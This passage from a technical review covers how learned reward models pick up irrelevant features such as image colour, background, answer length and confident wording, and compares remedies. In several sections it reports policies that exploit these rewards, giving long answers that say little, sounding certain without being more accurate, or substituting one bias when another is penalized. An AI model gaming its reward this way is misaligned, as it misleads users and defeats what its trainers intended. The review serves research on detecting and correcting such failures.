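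The formula for the number of comparisons needed can't account for such a large effect. In Tien and colleagues' tests, the stochastic teacher mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, which would raise that number by only about 13% if the errors were uniform flips. The teacher also chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, as the linear theory assumes. The damage probably came from the reward model's errors on behaviour outside the training data, which the theory doesn't measure.

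This is still limited evidence for a general interaction, because it comes from a single task and the EPIC comparisons for the same experiment averaged only three runs. The irrelevant inputs were real sensor readings, such as joint angles and head position, and some may have correlated with the reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a teacher makes random mistakes and the irrelevant features are independent random numbers.

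None of these experiments varies all three factors. A useful start would be to repeat Muslimani and colleagues' Cheetah-run tests with a teacher who flips 20% of labels. 10,000 such labels would carry at most about as much information as 3,600 correct ones. PEBBLE's return was 263 with 4,000 correct labels and 277 with 10,000, so if flips only removed information, its return should fall by about 15 points, too little to detect in five runs. A much larger drop would suggest that the reward model was memorizing wrong labels. Repeating the test without the random numbers in the observations would show whether those numbers had made the memorization worse.

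## Images and text, where irrelevant features are not separate inputs

In Cheetah-run, each random number has its own input, so a learner can in principle ignore it by cutting that input's connections. The background colour of an image and the length of a written answer are instead spread over many inputs that also contain relevant information.

A camera image of 84 by 84 pixels with three colour values each has 21,168 inputs. If the background fills 10,000 of them and turning on a lamp raises each of these by 0.2, a linear reward model with a weight of 0.001 on each would score a frame 2 points higher whenever the lamp is on. If a pruning method removed 80% of the connections from these background inputs, the other 2,000 could produce the same difference with weights of 0.005. Removing all of them would also hide relevant information, because a pixel that shows the background in one frame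 may show the robot's hand in the next.

A language model receives an answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word pieces, and the answer's length is the number of tokens. Deleting any particular token would not hide the length. Remedies for text and images therefore change the training pairs or act on what the network computes from its inputs.

### Swapped colours and backgrounds

Hwang and colleagues also ran their colour-swap test on the cubes using camera images. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary reward models, each trained on one task.

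| Task | Sensor readings, colours swapped | Images, original colours | Images, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Place | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Push | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Pull | 87% | 100% | 5% |

Swapping the colours reduced accuracy far more when the reward model took images as input. In the picking task, the two image accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if the swap reversed the model's ranking of every pair. Colour is probably easier to extract from pixels than size, since a cube's apparent size also depends on its distance from the camera.

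Training one reward model on all four tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Accuracy after the swap rose to 53% for picking and 59% for pulling. With the reason "the cube is larger" and the strict version of ReCouPLe, accuracy reached at least 96% in every task. When the model was trained on only picking and pushing, accuracy for picking was still 17% without reasons and reached only 71% with them.

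Hwang and colleagues also tested backgrounds, in two tasks where a robot arm pushes an object. In one task, all the preferred clips had a blue background and all the others had a grey one. The second task reversed this. When they swapped the backgrounds, ordinary reward models ranked only 23% and 11% of pairs correctly. A looser version of ReCouPLe, which lets other features affect the reward as long as the stated reason explains more of the preference, ranked 79% and 90% correctly.

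These tests are severe because colour or background predicted every training label. The image experiments also measured only how well the reward models ranked clips. A model that ranks most pairs backwards would probably train a bad policy, but the experiments don't show how much a weaker correlation between these features and the labels would harm a policy.

### Robots that learn from camera images

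*What Matters to You?* (2023) did train policies. In its hardest task, a simulated arm had to push two rectangular blocks to a goal together, on a table that also held cubes. Object colour was irrelevant. With 150 preference queries, policies trained on a reward model that scored each image directly succeeded at most about 10% of the time, compared with about 65% for policies trained on the true reward.

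The distractors can't account for all of this failure, because direct prediction also stayed at or below about 10% success in a simpler task without them. The learned reward's rank correlation with the true reward was 0.38 in the simpler task and 0.26 in the harder one, but the distractors may not explain all of this difference, because the harder task also required the arm to grasp a block. Other evidence suggests that irrelevant features contributed to the failure in both tasks. A map of the image areas that contributed most to the reward model's features highlighted the arm and the background. In the simpler task, the predicted reward rose during policy training while true success stayed near zero, which is the pattern of reward misidentification.

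*What Matters to You?* proposes RAPL, which uses the preferences to train the network that turns images into vectors. RAPL then rewards the robot when the robot's video resembles a preferred one. It reached about 65% in the task with distractors and about 45% in the simpler task with only 25 queries.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with changed lighting, textures and moving backgrounds. The method starts with ten labelled pairs and uses a pretrained video network to label thousands more by similarity. The resulting policies succeeded 77.6% of the time on average in two tasks when the video was undisturbed, and success ranged from 73.6% to 81.6% when it was disturbed. Only the clips awaiting labels were disturbed, and the reward models in these simulations apparently read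 the robot's state instead of pixels. The result therefore suggests that the video network's labels are robust, but it does not show whether a reward model can learn to ignore a changing background.

It is also unclear how many extra comparisons images require. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) started its image-based reward models with 150 comparisons and its state-based ones with 8, but it set these numbers in advance and did not measure the minimum either type needed.

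### Reward models for generated images

Developers also train and rank image generators with reward models learned from people's choices between pictures. These models' scores depend partly on properties that the person requesting a picture may not have asked for. In tests on filling in missing parts of images, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that one widely used model, HPSv2, favoured bright, detailed and vivid pictures, while another, PickScore, favoured dim, simple and muted ones. Averaging several reward models gave more balanced results, as one would expect if their biases differ.

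Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) measured how scores changed as edits to a face became stronger, and found a bias towards attractive faces that persisted whatever the caption. The models probably learned this bias from the people who rated the training images. ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste, was less affected. Some edits may have produced better-looking images than others, so part of the correlation could reflect image quality.

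Reward models can also miss a property that matters. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on common reward models kept producing structural flaws that the rewards did not penalize. A model that reads a picture and a text together may even neglect the picture. According to *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), such models learn text-only shortcuts that work on data resembling the training set but fail elsewhere. The paper's test is to remove the images and measure the remaining accuracy.

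### How a longer answer teaches a preference for length

Suppose someone asks how to store cooked rice and receives two answers. The short one is "Put it in the fridge." The long one is "Put it in the fridge within an hour and eat it by the next day." The person prefers the long answer because it contains three useful facts instead of one, but it also has 15 words instead of 5.

Suppose a linear reward model has one weight for the number of useful facts and one for length, measured in units of five words. The long answer is 2 higher on both features. If both weights start at zero, the label gives each an upward gradient of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a training step of size 0.2 raises both to 0.2. The model then scores the answers as follows.

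| Answer | Facts | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Long | 3 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Short, with a 15-word greeting | 1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Short, with two such greetings | 1 | 35 | 1.6 |

The person never expressed a preference for greetings, but the answer with two of them now has the highest score. More comparisons in which the better answer is also longer would increase both weights. To separate length from usefulness, the learner needs pairs in which the longer answer isn't more useful, for example because it says little. A policy trained on this reward can add words more easily than facts, so it has an incentive to produce long answers that say little, which the training pairs lacked.

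### Length and confidence in current reward models

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) summarizes early work by Singhal and colleagues, which found that reward models often gave long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they were. The 2026 paper also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text, because these can affect reward models' scores too.

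More recent reward models don't all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short or the long version.

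All five models had a statistically significant bias. The oldest design, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually chose the correct answer when it was much longer, so it was apparently responding to length. Several newer models made the opposite error and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

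In separate tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the models were also biased towards confident wording. All five significantly preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was introduced this way, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This bias can matter more than length bias, because a policy can learn to sound certain without becoming more accurate.

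### What policies do when training penalizes length

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a larger reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but the models also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

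Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a policy can no longer gain reward through length, it exploits another property that the reward model scores highly. That fits the preference for confident wording that Fein and colleagues measured. Part of the result could simply be that short answers have less room for doubts or intermediate reasoning. The training data for the reward model's family had also already been curated against long answers, so adding a length penalty may have overcorrected.

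Held-out comparisons would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. The difference appears only in the answers the new policy generates. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

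### Training pairs that isolate one property

Another remedy is to add comparisons that the original data lack. In the rice example, the learner could pair the short answer with the version that has one greeting and label them a tie. Both answers contain the same number of facts, so the label does not affect the weight on facts. The padded answer is 3 units longer, and the model predicts a 65% chance that it is preferred. The tie pushes the weight on length down with a strength of (0.65 − 0.5) × 3, or about 0.44. A pair of equally long answers, one of which contains a false statement, would raise the weight on correct facts without affecting the weight on length.

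Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, produce both kinds of pairs automatically. Their method, Crome, has four steps.

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. The better version gets the preference label.
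3. To create ties, Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so any remaining difference in length or style should not affect the score.
4. Crome keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original comparisons.

The main advantage over a length penalty is that nobody has to list the irrelevant properties in advance. The third step also doesn't need a language model to paraphrase an answer without changing its content, which the model may fail to do. But a network could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off-topic, so experiments have to test whether the ties help with ordinary questions.

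Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. RewardBench is a standard set of comparisons, and reWordBench changes inputs in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy for models based on Gemma-2-9B, with training pairs generated with the open model Gemma-3-27B.

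| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 points |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

Crome was the most accurate on both sets. But it lost almost as much accuracy as RRM when the inputs changed, so most of its advantage over RRM was already present on the unchanged inputs. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the pairs and the reward model was a Bradley-Terry model, Crome scored 84% on the safety comparisons and RRM 73%, but RRM led by 69% to 66% on the difficult chat comparisons.

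Every version of Crome trained with some kind of tie was more accurate than one trained only on pairs that differ in a relevant attribute. Ties from unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style.

Srivastava and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted reward, rather than training policies with reinforcement learning. With 32 answers, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. Selecting from 32 answers optimizes less strongly against a reward model than long training does, and the judge may have its own biases about style.

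For images, a learner can randomly vary an irrelevant property without writing new pairs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes, randomly changing the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation during training and adding noise to each pixel. Brightness then predicts the votes less well, so the model is less likely to rely on it. This is only safe for changes too small to affect which picture people would choose.

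### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs and trains both on the same human preferences. The loss encourages one output to capture the effect of length and the other to capture quality. ODIN discards the length output during reinforcement learning, so the policy can't earn reward through it.

If this worked perfectly in the rice example, the length output would give 0.2 for every five words and the quality output would give 0.2 for every fact. With the length output discarded, the long answer would score 0.6 and the short one 0.2, with or without greetings. The labels are the same as before, but the model fits them with two outputs instead of a single score.

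Separating length from quality depends on the loss, because the labels alone don't show how much of a preference is due to length. If the better answer is almost always longer, some of the reward for useful facts may end up in the length output and be lost when that output is discarded. The quality output can also still reward confident wording, which the length output doesn't measure, and the policy can then exploit it.

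### Removing length inside the network

Fein and colleagues correct an existing reward model without retraining it. They feed it long and short versions of correct answers and average the values in its last hidden layer for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents length. They then replace every hidden vector $h$ with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

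which removes the part of $h$ along that direction. This does roughly what cutting a connection does for a separate input, but for a feature that the network computes itself.

The correction significantly reduced length bias in the mathematics test without significantly lowering accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It also reduced the preference for confident wording, but was much less effective against sycophancy (agreement with whatever the user believes) and preferences for the style of particular language models. A single direction apparently doesn't capture those properties.

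Corrections to the score itself can also fail because many of them remove the correlation between length and reward across all questions, while a policy chooses between answers to the same question. Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The overall correlation between length and score is zero, but for each question, the answer with 100 more words scores one point higher.

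### Limiting what the reward can use

An information bottleneck restricts how much the reward model can retain about an answer. The network turns the answer into a vector $z$ with random noise added, and only $z$ determines the reward. In the usual form of the method, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference loss, $x$ is the question and answer, $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of $z$ for that input, and $\mathcal N(0, I)$ is pure standard normal noise. If $z$ contains no information about the answer, the second term can be zero.

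For one coordinate with variance 1, the KL divergence is half its squared mean. A property that moves the mean to +1 or −1 therefore adds 0.5 to the KL divergence, or 0.05 to the total loss if $\beta$ is 0.1. Keeping the property reduces the total loss only if it lowers the preference loss by more than 0.05. Properties that barely help predict the labels don't lower it that much, so the bottleneck makes the model less likely to memorize details of individual answers.

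*InfoRM* (2024) applies this idea to reward models for language, and also uses $z$ to detect when a policy begins to exploit the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses it to restrain the policy during training. But a bottleneck does not distinguish causes from correlations. If long answers usually win, keeping information about length lowers the preference loss, so the bottleneck can let it through. When length and usefulness predict the labels equally well, the objective does not favour usefulness.

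### When length matters

Removing every effect of length would also be a mistake. Someone who asks for a one-sentence summary has reason to prefer a short answer, and instructions that leave out a step are worse than complete ones. Formatting can matter too, since a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow but adds nothing to a one-word answer. For images, brightness is relevant when the prompt asks for a forest at night.

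A correction that is too strong also reverses some correct rankings. If the weight on length in the rice example fell from 0.2 to −0.3, the long answer would score −0.3 and the short one −0.1, so the reward model would rank the answer with fewer useful facts higher. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work that found such overcorrection in existing methods, and their own results suggest that it also occurs with newer reward models.

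They therefore aim to keep length from changing the reward when the correctness of the answer is held fixed, which is a narrower goal than complete neutrality. Lamparth and colleagues similarly define a feature as irrelevant if it doesn't help predict the true reward once all the other listed features are known. By this definition, length is irrelevant in the rice example if the number of useful facts is one of the listed features. If it isn't, length is relevant because it partly indicates how many useful facts the answer contains.

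The definition also depends on which answers are in the data. Among answers of 5 to 15 words, extra length may do no harm, but few people would want 500 words on storing rice. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by optimizing at least two different starting policies, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. In their own experiment, the penalty would have looked successful if they had measured only length.
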